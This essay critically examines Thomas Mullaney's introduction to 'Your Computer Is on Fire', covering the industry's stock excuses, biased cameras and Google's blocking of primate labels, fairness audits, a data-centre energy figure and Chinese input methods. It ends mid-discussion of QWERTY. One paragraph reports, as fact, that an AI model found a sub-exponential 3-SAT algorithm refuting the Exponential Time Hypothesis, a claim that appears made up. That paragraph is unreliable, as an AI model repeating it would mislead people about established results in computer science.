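# Thomas S. Mullaney's critique of techno-utopian narratives in "Your Computer Is on Fire"

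## What Mullaney's introduction argues

Thomas S. Mullaney is a professor of history at Stanford University who studies China and the history of information technology. He criticizes techno-utopianism, the belief that new technology by itself brings social progress and can solve the problems it causes. He does so most bluntly in his introduction, fewer than ten pages long, to *Your Computer Is on Fire* (2021), a collection of essays he edited with Benjamin Peters, Mar Hicks and Kavita Philip.

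MIT Press released the book on March 9, 2021. It has sixteen chapters in three parts, plus two introductions and two afterwords. Two conferences at Stanford and one at the Computer History Museum in California led up to it, and the title comes from a 2018 symposium, as Kneese notes in *Chasing White Supremacy into Tech’s Lairs* (2021), a review of the book. Each editor wrote one of the four introductions and afterwords alone. Mullaney wrote the first introduction and Hicks the second, so the two may not make the same claims.

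### Stock phrases and lullabies

Mullaney begins by complaining that humanists and social scientists who study computing get daily reminders that most technologists ignore their work. Technologists, he writes, see them as technophobes who either don't understand the machines or envy the people who build them. He compares this reputation to that of street preachers whose signs announce the end of the world. The critics also face a charge of bad faith, since they teach and write with the devices they complain about. Mullaney's complaint is a little self-interested, since he is a scholar arguing that scholars deserve a better hearing, and he cites no survey of what technologists think. It mainly sets up a contrast with the builders, whose haste and self-assurance, he says, win them admiration even when their systems fail.

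He then lists failures and gives the answer he expects from the industry for each. The industry would blame bad actors when firms sell surveillance systems to authoritarian regimes, and say the terms of usage allow companies to watch their customers on an unprecedented scale. It would call automation that wipes out whole sectors of work "creative destruction", the economists' term for new industries displacing old ones. It would blame the shortage of women and minorities in technical jobs on "a pipeline problem", meaning that schools send too few of them forward, and cameras' failure to register Black faces on "bad training data".

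The phrases all place the cause with a customer, a user who clicked "agree", or schools, and never with the firm's own way of working. Mullaney objects to the solutions that follow from these explanations, which nearly always involve the same methods and people that produced the trouble and so leave technologists with a monopoly on repair as well as on building. He does not try to show that any of the explanations is false, and some must be true some of the time. The passage offers little evidence. His footnotes document three of the failures but none of the replies, so readers have to recognise the phrases from experience, as most probably can. Later in the book, the historian Janet Abbate also addresses the pipeline explanation. According to Loeb's summary in *Burn It All*, another review, she argues that equal numbers will not be enough until the work means as much to people who don't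 share Silicon Valley's values.

Mullaney is as suspicious of the soothing terms used before a failure, such as "virtual reality", "human error" and "the Cloud", as he is of the excuses made after one. He calls these terms lullabies and wants people to hear them as warning sirens. He attacks both techno-utopianism and technoneutrality, the belief that technology has no politics of its own and that only its users do good or harm. He lists many things people should stop taking for granted, from the white plastic of humanoid robots and the supposedly accentless speech of virtual assistants to algorithmic policing and weapons that select their own targets.

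The best explanation of why a word like "cloud" matters so much is in the first chapter, by the historian Nathan Ensmenger. By his figures, a typical data centre draws 350 to 500 megawatts of power and needs about 400,000 gallons of fresh water a day for cooling. Lawmakers eventually responded when ordinary factories fouled rivers or maimed workers. *Best Business Books 2021* (strategy+business, 2021) summarises the argument that the computer industry has largely escaped such regulation, partly because the metaphor leads people to think of its plants as weightless. It is debatable how much the metaphor explains compared with lobbying or the industry's newness, but Ensmenger at least offers a mechanism, while Mullaney covers the subject too quickly to offer one.

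### Three senses of fire

Mullaney uses "fire" in three senses, and each sense governs one part of the book.

Computers literally run hot, and Mullaney puts data centres at more than 2 percent of global energy use, citing a 2018 article in *Yale Environment 360*. He extends the idea of burning to metabolism, meaning the bodies of the people who keep the machines going, including miners, cable layers, call-centre operators and electronic-waste recyclers. Some work among toxic by-products. Others are content moderators, who check users' posts against a platform's rules and can develop post-traumatic stress disorder from spending days looking at violence and child abuse so that others don't have to. Mullaney concludes that everything that happens "virtually" or "autonomously" happens offline first, and often involves people whose labour is deliberately hidden.

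The fire in the title also stands for an emergency. Courts, lenders and governments now rely on software for decisions that can ruin or end lives, and the people who write the software build their own values into it, knowingly or not. Mullaney's central claim is that an inequality becomes nearly impossible to challenge once it is in code. It is more durable there and harder to see, and no human can readily audit it, whereas in society people can, at least in theory, fight over it openly.

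Mullaney gives no worked example, but Safiya Umoja Noble's chapter on robots contains one. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others and so make more arrests there. The arrest statistics then become data for a policing system. According to strategy+business's account of Noble's argument, an engineer looking at the data often can't tell how much of the pattern reflects crime and how much reflects patrolling. People who believe that mathematics cannot discriminate trust the system's results anyway. The dataset is also reused in later systems, so the bias can persist after a biased officer has retired or faced a complaint.

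Mullaney states the claim about auditing too strongly. Ordinary users found the camera faults he lists, and his footnotes lead to the YouTube video and the Flickr photograph in which they made them public. Testing a machine from outside can even be easier than testing a person, since the same trial can be repeated a thousand times. But those users could not look at the code or data behind the faults, or make anyone change it. So the claim holds better for finding the causes of a bias and fixing it than for detecting that it exists.

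Finally, Mullaney says that fire spreads, sometimes along a steady front and sometimes by a single ember that lands far away. He means that nobody can confidently forecast where computing will next do harm or good, so critics have trouble deciding where to spend their effort. His examples are developments that people missed because they were looking elsewhere. By 2016, China had led the world in supercomputing for the seventh time in a row. The world's largest mobile-money business was M-Pesa, an African cellphone system. Many of those phones had a text-entry method that North Americans invented and Koreans were the first to adopt in earnest. He ends the passage by asking where to fight fires and where to light them, so the spread he has in mind includes welcome uses of the technology as well as new forms of domination.

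Despite the emergency he describes, Mullaney calls the book "a call to arms", not a call of despair, and grants that computing is often indispensable and sometimes awe-inspiring. He also worries about stereotype threat, the finding in psychology that people may do worse at a task when reminded of a low opinion of their group. A book that dwelt on sexism and racism in computing could therefore put off the students it means to defend. He hopes these students will instead take jobs in science and engineering and agitate from inside. To support this aim, the editors kept the chapters short so that teachers could assign them in clusters to engineering students as well as humanities students, according to a long endnote.

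### The rule against hedging

In the introduction, Mullaney sets an unusual rule that every chapter must be a direct declaration of fact. Contributors who believe that computing is sexist by design, for example, must say so outright and not soften the thesis with a phrase such as "can be thought of as". The rule explains chapter titles such as "The Cloud Is a Factory", "Sexism Is a Feature, Not a Bug" and "Typing Is Dead".

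Mullaney is writing for two audiences. The first is engineers, who he thinks have found it easy to ignore heavily qualified criticism. A flat assertion forces them to agree or argue back, and he welcomes argument as long as they don't evade the point. The second is his own colleagues, and he concedes that the people who dismiss them are partly right. Even critics who know the technical systems well "pull their punches" (roughly his phrase) by writing that one thing "is analogous to" another, so readers can't tell whether the author means it or is only suggesting a way of seeing.

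This is a fair criticism of academic prose, but the rule treats two kinds of hedge as one. "Can be thought of as" is often merely timid, and prose improves without it. "Often", "in this industry" and "so far" tell the reader how much the evidence covers, so an author who drops them makes a larger claim. The chapter titles suggest that the contributors felt this difficulty. Peters's title, "A Network Is Not a Network", can't be read as a plain statement of fact. Readers need the chapter itself to learn that he is comparing American, Soviet and Chilean computer networks, and that such projects tend to surprise their designers. In Noah Wardrip-Fruin's title, "You Can't Make Games About Much", the word "Much" is the hedge.

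### "Your AI Is a Human"

Sarah T. Roberts's chapter is the best test of the rule, since its title is a universal claim about a technology that has changed a great deal since 2021. The chapter concerns the people who moderate social media, also the subject of her earlier book, *Behind the Screen* (2019). She writes that humans, many of them contractors or employees of third-party companies, did most of the moderation that looked automatic to users, a passage Harrison quotes in a review of *Your Computer Is On Fire*. Platforms also used software. getAbstract's summary of the book lists filters for keywords and web addresses, hashing (matching a file's digital fingerprint against those of known files) and machine learning. But people still had to decide what the software should flag, and after scandals over election influence and fake accounts, the big platforms had to hire more human moderators.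 Roberts calls the wish to put AI everywhere "aspirational at its core", a phrase Loeb also picks out.

Her title is therefore close to literally true of content moderation around 2020. It contradicts a specific sales pitch and shows that moderators suffer when people believe that pitch, because a moderator whom nobody knows about will have trouble getting better pay or psychological care.

The title becomes problematic when it is read as a claim about AI in general, a claim the book also makes. getAbstract quotes an unnamed contributor as writing that AI "will always be both made up of and reliant upon human intelligence", and also reliant upon human intervention.

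On October 16, 2026, an internal research model at the AI company Anthropic found a new algorithm for 3-SAT. This is the famous computer science problem of deciding whether any setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables *n*. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so the hypothesis is false. The model wrote 14 million tokens (fragments of words) on the way to the core algorithm and had "no human input", according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Nobody was working behind the scenes the way contractors do for a platform's filter. Researchers later helped improve the presentation. The proof also exists in Lean, a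 language in which a computer checks each step.

In the introduction, Mullaney makes the same point about hidden workers as the title "Your AI Is a Human", but he qualifies it with "often", and his version has aged better. The title could be defended on the grounds that people built the model, that it learned from what people wrote, and that the paper lists 92 references, including the 1971 paper by Stephen Cook on which the study of such problems rests. All of this is true, but it reduces "your AI is a human" to "humans made your AI", which no technology company has denied. Read that way, the title loses the force that the rule against hedging was meant to give it.

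The surviving claim is that much of the AI people use depends on work that the seller hides and pays badly for. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2025) supports this, counting data annotation, the labelling of examples from which a model learns, among the tasks that are crucial to AI but still largely unrecognised and underpaid. The researchers Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri named such jobs "ghost work" in 2019. According to the Social Science Research Council, the workers are usually vulnerable people in Asia, Latin America and Africa who take short tasks through online platforms or specialised firms and earn less than two dollars an hour for producing and labelling training data. Users who correct a system's output are usually unpaid.

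Anthropic's statement does not conflict with any of this, because a system can work alone on a problem even if many people were paid to help make it. The statement covers the search for an algorithm, not who prepared the model's training data or on what terms.

How much a given product depends on people while it runs is a separate question, and companies dispute the answer. According to press reports, Amazon's supposedly automated shops relied on about 1,000 workers, most of them in India, who tracked customers by hand. Noema's *The Human Cost Of Our AI-Driven Future* recounts that Amazon denied the number and denied that anyone watched shoppers live, but agreed that it had hired people to review videos and validate purchases. Both accounts have people watching videos, but they differ over whether those people were doing the machine's job or checking it. The phrase "Your AI is a human" doesn't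 distinguish between these two roles, though the difference matters to shoppers, regulators and workers.

### What reviewers made of the tone and the remedies

Most reviewers liked the bluntness. Loeb credits the declarative style with much of the book's power and enjoys watching critics of technology go on the offensive for once. Loeb contrasts this with *The Computer Age*, a mostly cheerful volume that the same publisher, MIT Press, brought out in 1979. Its editors put the dissenting computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in a separate section for critiques and printed two rebuttals after him. Maceviciute (2022), in a review of *Your computer is on fire*, finds no hysteria in the book and compares it to a calm, firm voice directing people to the emergency exit. The blogger alexwlchan, in *Your Computer is on Fire*, found the collection powerful but "a bit of a slog".

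Kneese's praise of the authors for keeping to case studies and "resisting the lure of broad declarations" is the odd one. It fits the chapters well but hardly fits their titles. The book may persuade through its detail, and the broad declarations may mostly serve to attract readers. Praise from historians and media scholars is weak evidence for Mullaney's rule, which he designed to stop engineers from looking away.

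Reviewers disagreed about the book's remedies. strategy+business, a management magazine, named it the best book on technology that year but noted that it offers companies no concrete recommendations and outlines no broad policy changes. Lindsay Clark made a similar complaint in *The Register*, a technology news site, in August 2021, writing that for a call to arms, the book has too few specifics on regulating AI, protecting privacy, breaking up monopolies or taxing the firms fairly. Maceviciute, however, found "an interesting agenda of improvements" in it.

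These judgements are compatible because the reviewers were looking for different things. Readers who want to know what kind of action to take will find some advice. In the second introduction, Hicks urges them to support workers, vote for regulation and protest, though this won't help anyone drafting a statute. VentureBeat's *Your Computer Is On Fire draws on tech history to critique AI* (2021) observed that the editors took pains to deny that things are hopeless. Mullaney, however, offers less advice than Hicks and describes only one route, for students who enter technical fields and agitate there.

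Two of his contributors give reasons to doubt that entering will do much by itself. Abbate's chapter is titled "Coding Is Not Empowerment". Sreela Sarkar's, "Skills Will Not Set You Free", follows women in Seelampur, a district near New Delhi, through a computer training course. Harrison reports that most graduates found no job in the formal economy, and those who did usually got low-level ones. Mullaney's plan therefore depends on the agitating. Kneese is more specific about what that would involve. She argues in her review that learning to code won't change the structure of the industry, but organising with co-workers might. She cites Amazon warehouse staff, gig drivers and the Tech Workers Coalition, which by 2021 had a chapter in Bangalore as well as its first in the Bay Area.

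## Biased cameras and photo labels: faults or structure?

Three of the failures listed in Mullaney's introduction involve cameras or photo software that worked worse for people who weren't white. The excuses he supplies are "bad training data" for a webcam, "a bug, not a feature" for a blink warning, and "they fixed it in the next release" for an offensive photo label. The wording is his own, so what the companies said and whether they made the repairs are worth checking.

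### The webcam and the blink warning

In December 2009, a white employee of a Texas recreational vehicle dealer posted a YouTube video of herself and a Black colleague trying out the webcam on an HP Pavilion laptop. The software was meant to find a face and keep it in the frame. The camera zoomed in on her and panned to follow her, but it stopped moving whenever her colleague came into view. When TIME published *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* a month later, the video had almost 2 million views.

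HP responded on a company blog on December 21, eleven days after the video went up, according to *HP Investigating Alleged Racist Facial-Tracking Software* (Ferguson, 2009). Tom's Hardware's *Face Tracking HP Webcams Can't Track Black Faces* quotes HP's explanation that the software relied on "standard algorithms" that measured the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose. HP believed the camera might have trouble with this contrast when too little light fell on the face. The company did not blame training data. It linked to instructions for adjusting the settings, and two consumer magazines got the adjustment to work.

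The explanation is plausible, and TIME adds another cause. Webcam software of the time could not process full video, so it discarded detail before analysing each image. Steve Russell, whose company made face recognition for security cameras, said that more diverse training pictures wouldn't help if the system could not register the detail. The excuse Mullaney supplies for this case may therefore be wrong. But poor light can't fully explain the failure either. TIME reports that Sensible Vision, whose face-recognition software came with some Dell computers, tested the same video and easily detected the man's face. The firm had a product to sell, but its test suggests that HP could have done better with the technology of 2009. HP declined to say how it had tested the webcam.

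The blink warning came from a Nikon Coolpix S630 that Joz Wang, a Taiwanese-American consultant, and her brother had bought their mother for Mother's Day that year. Whenever they smiled for a portrait, the screen showed "Did someone blink?" The message disappeared only when her brother opened his eyes so wide that he looked "bug-eyed".

An eye may take up only a few pixels in such an image, so the designers had to set a threshold between open and closed. A lenient threshold misses half-blinks, and a strict one sets off the warning for people with narrow eyes. Better hardware would reduce these errors, but as long as some remain, somebody chooses which customers they affect. Nikon said it was working to make the warning more accurate but did not answer TIME's questions about how it had designed the feature.

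One of Wang's readers remarked that people might have expected a Japanese company to think of Asian eyes. This counts against the simple explanation that white engineers forgot about everyone else, though well-known brands often got their software from parts suppliers. The webcam fault also appeared in two of Sony's latest cameras, which tended not to detect people with dark complexions when the magazine tried them.

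*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a more serious version of the blink error, in which a system automatically rejected an Asian man's passport photo because his eyes were "closed", although they were open. On a family camera this mistake is insulting and a nuisance, but in a passport application it makes it harder for a person to get a document they need. Fixing Nikon's camera would not have helped him, which is the best reason to treat the blink warning as more than one company's bug.

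### Google's missing gorillas

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. Within a couple of months, Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas", a word with a long history as a racist insult. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". One of its engineers said that the app would stop applying the label to groups of images and that the company was working on longer-term fixes.

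Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology blamed bad training data, specifically too few images of Black people, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). They also said Google had not asked enough of its staff to try the feature before release. Their account is hard to check from outside the company, but their point about testing matters as much as their point about data, since broader testing might have caught the error whatever its cause.

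Google's promised repair was a block on certain words. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images, many of them of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", though searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked the four terms.

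Five years later The New York Times ran a smaller test with 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. It also no longer found baboons or orangutans, so the block had apparently widened since 2018. A spokesperson said Google had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates, and Apple declined to comment.

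The two tests and Google's confirmations establish that the company blocked the labels, but not that the underlying software still confused Black people with apes. When reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, the company's tool for searching with pictures, it did not name the animal but returned photos of other gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer-vision researcher, speculated that Google and Apple might by then have been able to tell people from primates but were afraid of damaging their reputations if they were wrong. Google may have fixed the recogniser and kept the block anyway, and its customers had no way to find out.

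The block was also a sensible choice. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while", because few people need to search for a gorilla and a single repeat of the error would do great harm. With billions of users, even a very rare error will reach somebody. But blocking a label is different from repairing the fault, and the phrase "they fixed it in the next release" hides the difference. Google had not used that phrase and had spoken of longer-term fixes, so Mullaney's quip describes the industry's defenders more fairly than it describes the company.

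The same kind of error came back in Google's Nest home-security camera. According to a former employee, the camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and Google rushed out a correction before customers got the product. This is evidence for both sides, because the earlier repair had not carried over to the new camera, but Google's testing had improved enough to catch the problem.

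Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of the gorilla block since 2023, and the evidence from 2026 is anecdotal. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints that the app's new AI search struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The same users complain about its searches for text, so the cause may be poor search rather than a block. In August, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relayed one user's report that searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing while "hemp" worked. If the report is right, Google still blocks words in searches of people's private photo libraries, for reasons unrelated to race.

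Image models still misclassified people as animals after 2015. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, a Google model, labeled a human in an altered test image "monkey" despite an instruction in the prompt not to guess. The test images included cases already known to cause problems, so the result can't be used to estimate an error rate or as evidence of a racial gap.

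### The monopoly on repair

Mullaney says that technologists have an obvious motive for explaining failures in this way. He compresses the argument into one sentence, but it has several steps:

1. Every harm that a computer system does is a technical fault.
2. Only people with technical skill and access to the system can mend a technical fault.
3. Most of the people with both work for the company that built it.
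4. So the company should control the repair as well as the building.

Mullaney attacks step 1. But even if step 1 were true, the conclusion would still depend on a premise left unstated in these cases, that whoever can fix a system should also decide what counts as broken or fixed. There is little reason to accept this. A building inspector can condemn a wall without knowing how to lay bricks. The HP webcam may have had a purely technical fault, yet two people in a Texas showroom identified it before HP acknowledged it.

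So Mullaney could accept all the industry's excuses and still reject its monopoly on repair. That position would be stronger than his own, because he would not have to show that any given failure is more than a bug. The Google case would be his best example. Google decided what the harm was, chose the remedy and judged when it had done enough, while its customers could only run searches and guess at what had changed.

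He is less careful about who holds the monopoly. His term "technologists" covers both companies and people with technical training, but the most effective challenge to the companies' control came from computer scientists.

### What the audits changed

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent and 86.2 percent of two collections of faces that researchers used for testing. A program could score well on such a collection while often failing on darker-skinned people. They therefore built a new collection balanced by gender and skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology. The programs got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7 percent of the time, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8 percent.

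All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and found that errors for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested two companies left out of the original audit. Amazon's program misclassified 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women, and that of Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.50 percent. This comparison makes the study persuasive, because if the whole industry had been improving, the companies that escaped the first audit should have improved too. However, two companies are a small control group, and the original three may have had updates under way already.

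These results are the strongest evidence for the view that Mullaney is too gloomy. Two researchers measured the kind of bias he calls largely unassailable, and the companies responsible reduced it in less than a year, presumably with many of the same engineers. His complaint that solutions come from the people who caused the trouble is somewhat weaker when those people can solve it.

But they solved it after outsiders had told them what to look for, and the improvement was narrow. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested three companies' programs on photographs of 80 celebrities, with equal numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned men and women. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest accuracy among these four groups in October 2019.

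| Company | Earlier public audit of gender guesses | Gap in guessing gender | Gap in guessing age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | No | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap on the task that auditors had publicly embarrassed them over. They still did far worse at estimating the age of darker-skinned women, where a guess within eight years counted as correct. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only what the auditors measure. The sample is small and consists of famous faces, and four of the six authors worked at Google, which was not among the companies tested. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the companies had been checking for unequal performance on their own.

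The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive matches two different people and can make an innocent person a suspect. In 2019 NIST reported that false-positive rates differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, depending on the algorithm. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites this report as a sign that the bias is systemic rather than specific to particular models.

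That reading goes a little too far, because NIST also found some highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives. Several algorithms from China had low false-positive rates for East Asian faces, on which other software did badly. The place where a company develops its product and the faces it uses seem to matter a great deal, and a company can change both. NIST has tested many newer algorithms since, so these rates, like those of the audits, describe the industry of several years ago.

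The audits therefore refute the claim that bias in code cannot be corrected, and they support the claim that companies should not be the only judges of their own repairs. They also show that a fault can have a structural cause without doing structural harm, meaning harm that continues after the fault is fixed. A company that tests its camera on too few kinds of people has a structural problem, but once the camera is fixed and can follow a customer's face, that customer no longer has a complaint about the camera.

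### Harm from a system that works

One way to separate faults from structure is to ask what harm would remain if the system worked equally well for everybody. Very little would remain with the webcam and the blink warning, but a good deal would with face analysis. Raji and colleagues argue that guessing gender from a face can do harm even when the guess is correct, since the task promotes stereotypes and excludes people who are neither men nor women. Many of the programs they tested were also on offer to police, immigration or military agencies. Recognising darker-skinned people more accurately will lead to fewer false accusations, but it will also make surveillance of them more effective, which would presumably benefit the authoritarian regimes on Mullaney's list.

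In a milder case from 2016, a Google image search for "three black teenagers" returned police mugshots, while "three white kids" returned mostly pictures of happy children. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes Google's reply that its results reflected what was on the web and how people described it. This may well have been true. If so, the engineers had no malfunction to correct, but the results could still influence what people believed about Black teenagers.

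Fixing a biased system can also cause harm. In 2019 Google tried to improve face recognition on Android phones by collecting more scans of people with dark skin, and its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students. The New York Times reports that Google executives called this "very disturbing". IBM had gathered a more diverse set of faces from Flickr, whose users had agreed to share their pictures but not to appear in a face-recognition dataset. Both companies were correcting the shortage of data that critics had complained about. Accuracy scores measure the benefit of the new pictures but not how the companies obtained them.

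### The data-centre figure

Because Mullaney insists on flat declarations, his own numbers are open to scrutiny, including his claim that data centres use "more than 2 percent" of global energy. The International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, which is only part of its total energy use.

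Electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy that final users consume. The rest includes the petrol in cars, the gas in boilers and the coal in steelworks. A fifth of 1.5 percent is 0.3 percent, so Mullaney's figure is about seven times too high for 2024. Counting the fuel that power stations waste as heat would raise the share somewhat, but not close to 2 percent. He probably made the common mistake of presenting an estimate for electricity as one for energy.

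The figure was probably too high when he wrote, even for electricity alone. The agency says data centres' consumption had grown by about 12 percent a year since 2017, which implies they used roughly half as much in 2018 as in 2024, or about 1 percent of the world's electricity. The agency expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours, or just under 3 percent of the total. If that forecast holds, the claim of "more than 2 percent of global electricity use" will be true before the end of the decade.

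## The keyboard: Mullaney's case against inevitability

Inevitability is the belief that technology can develop along only one path and that people must adapt to it. Mullaney argues against it in his histories, chiefly in "Typing Is Dead", his chapter at the end of the third part of *Your Computer Is on Fire*, and in *The Chinese Computer* (2024), which follows the engineers who got machines designed for the alphabet to write Chinese. His introduction to *Your Computer Is on Fire* does not explicitly make this argument, but comes closest when it lists the dominance of English and the Latin alphabet among the norms to question. Loeb says the book as a whole makes clear that computing did not have to turn out as it has.

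### A machine for the wrong script

A typewriter has a few dozen keys and moves along one space after each keystroke, which suits English. Written Chinese has more than 80,000 characters, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *80,000-plus characters, one keyboard*, and a typist can't build one stroke by stroke on a machine that moves on after the first. The Computer History Museum's *Creating the Chinese Computer* (2024) reports Mullaney's view that Chinese became "a problem" only when such machines arrived, and that people then blamed the language for the mismatch. Some reformers wanted to abolish the characters, and Mao Zedong called for a Latin alphabet. Radiolab's *The Wubi Effect* (2020) reports a saying in 1970s China that computers were the gravediggers of Chinese characters.

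Other scripts posed similar problems. In *Autocomplete*, a South China Morning Post column, Lo quotes Mullaney's remark in "Typing Is Dead" that engineers performed "invasive surgery" on writing systems to fit them to QWERTY, the standard keyboard. Early Thai typewriters left out letters that wouldn't fit. Ottoman and Arab reformers proposed writing Arabic in separate letters, although its letters had always joined. Educated local elites were often the keenest to make such changes, so Westerners did not simply impose the machine on everyone else.

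### Seven letters and a choice

Chinese computing avoided most of this surgery by changing what a keystroke means. Moser, in *The Chinese Computer*, a review of the book, quotes Mullaney's example of a user who wants to write 中华人民共和国, "the People's Republic of China". In pinyin, the official spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, this is *Zhonghua renmin gongheguo*. The user works with an input method, software that turns keystrokes into characters the keyboard does not have:

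1. The user types *zhrmghg*, the first letter of each of the seven syllables.
2. The software searches its memory for phrases that match and shows a short list of candidates, with the likeliest first.
3. The user picks one with another keystroke. The letters disappear and the seven characters take their place.

That makes eight keystrokes for a phrase that takes 23 letters in full pinyin. Mullaney calls this kind of writing hypography, in which the writer types instructions for retrieving a character instead of spelling it out. The typed letters never become part of the text, and another input method could use quite different keys for the same phrase. English has hypography too, for example in court stenography, but it is a specialist skill there, while hundreds of millions of people use it every day in Chinese.

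Mullaney invites readers to try the same trick in English by typing *sicttasdtamlamt*, the initials of a famous passage from a Shakespeare sonnet. Their computers probably won't recognise it. Moser replies that Google suggested the sonnet's first line after seven keystrokes. He adds that initials work well in Chinese because nearly every syllable is a unit of meaning and only about 36 syllables begin with *c*, compared with at least 35,000 English words. This comparison overstates the advantage of Chinese, since one syllable can stand for dozens of characters, but Moser is right that some of the speed comes from the language rather than the method.

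### From the Sinotype to Wubi

The idea of retrieval is older than the personal computer. In 1947 the novelist Lin Yutang unveiled the MingKwai, a mechanical typewriter whose first few keystrokes brought up characters to choose from instead of printing anything. It failed commercially. Samuel Caldwell, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who knew no Chinese, developed the idea further after a student told him that Chinese characters have a "spelling", meaning that people write the strokes of a character in a set order.

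Caldwell planned a machine, the Sinotype, on which the operator would key in strokes in that order. He and the Harvard linguist Yang Lien-sheng analysed 2,121 common characters and found that the median character needed five or six strokes to distinguish it from the others. A character of 15 strokes might therefore appear after the first five or six, as *Samuel H, Caldwell Develops the Sinotype* explains. The strokes served as an address in the machine's memory, not as a drawing, and the operator could stop as soon as the address was unique. By 1959 Caldwell had a working system with a form of autocompletion.

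Memory remained a problem for decades. At about 32 bytes each, enough for a grid of 16 by 16 dots, the 8,000 most common Chinese characters took up 256 kilobytes. The Apple II, a popular home computer of the late 1970s, had a fifth of that memory. Printers also had to be modified, because their pins were too coarse to print a legible character.

Wang Yongmin, an engineer at a secret defence institute, developed Wubi, an input method based on the shapes of characters. He and a small staff broke 10,000 characters into parts, wrote each part on a card and sorted the 120,000 cards into piles. After five years of breaking up characters and re-sorting the parts, they had 125 components, about five for each key. To write the character for "river", a user presses the key for the "water" component and then the key for "work".

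In a national competition in 2013, Huang Zhenyu used Wubi to type 221.9 characters a minute for 20 minutes, which Mullaney equates to more than 200 English words a minute. Moser wonders whether Mullaney overvalues speed, since most people prefer a method that is easy to learn, and Wubi takes a lot of learning.

Pinyin input still became dominant. Chinese children learn pinyin at school, and Mullaney told Radiolab that the state promotes it to unify the spoken language. Wubi depends only on what a character looks like, so a Cantonese speaker can use it without knowing any Mandarin, but has to learn the standard pronunciation to use pinyin.

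### Other paths, and who did the work

This history shows that the reformers who thought China had to choose between its characters and modern machines were wrong. It also shows that the solution could have taken many forms, and efficiency alone did not determine which ones people used. A computer scientist interviewed by Radiolab recalls more than 1,000 input methods, which used shapes, sounds, numerical codes or the four corners of each character.

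The case also shows that a design can feel effortless to some people because others do the extra work. In the late 1940s Lois Lew, who demonstrated an electric Chinese typewriter for IBM, had to memorise a four-digit number for each character. None of the early personal computers exported to China in the 1980s could handle Chinese without modification. Users and local engineers made the changes, and companies such as Apple and Microsoft later built them into their own systems, according to the Computer History Museum. People typing in English had no reason to notice this work. In Sixth Tone's *Decoding the Chinese Computer* (2025), Mullaney says that Western-dominated technology forced half of humankind to be "weird". He wouldn't wish that on an enemy, but he thinks it also made people more willing to try new things.

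But not all of his evidence supports this case. *The Chinese Computer* has a chapter on inventors who tried to replace QWERTY with a Chinese keyboard, and Contingent Magazine's *Pieces That A Machine Can Comprehend* (2024) notes that they all failed. In another review, Zhu (2026) finds the book so neatly organised that pinyin's triumph can itself look inevitable.

The history of Chinese input is also in some tension with the introduction, which mocks the assurance that "we can always code our way out", because engineers did code their way out of this problem. Mullaney could answer that most of them were not the people who had caused it. That is a good answer, and it makes this history better evidence against letting only the people who caused a problem fix it than against technical solutions.

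### Was QWERTY an accident?

In both "Typing Is Dead" and *The Chinese Computer*, Mullaney discusses an essay by the economist Paul David that made QWERTY the textbook case of lock-in. A market is locked in when it stays with a poor standard because switching has become too costly. "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (David, 1985) starts with the printer Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that the metal arms carrying the letters would jam less often. By the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rivals had no such arms and offered a layout whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words.

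In David's account, QWERTY won because touch typing began on it in the late 1880s and three forces then kept it in place. Typists' skills were worth most on the keyboard they had learned, so employers and typists each had reason to choose whatever the other was choosing. The system also became cheaper to use as more people joined it. Finally, typists were hard to retrain but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY.

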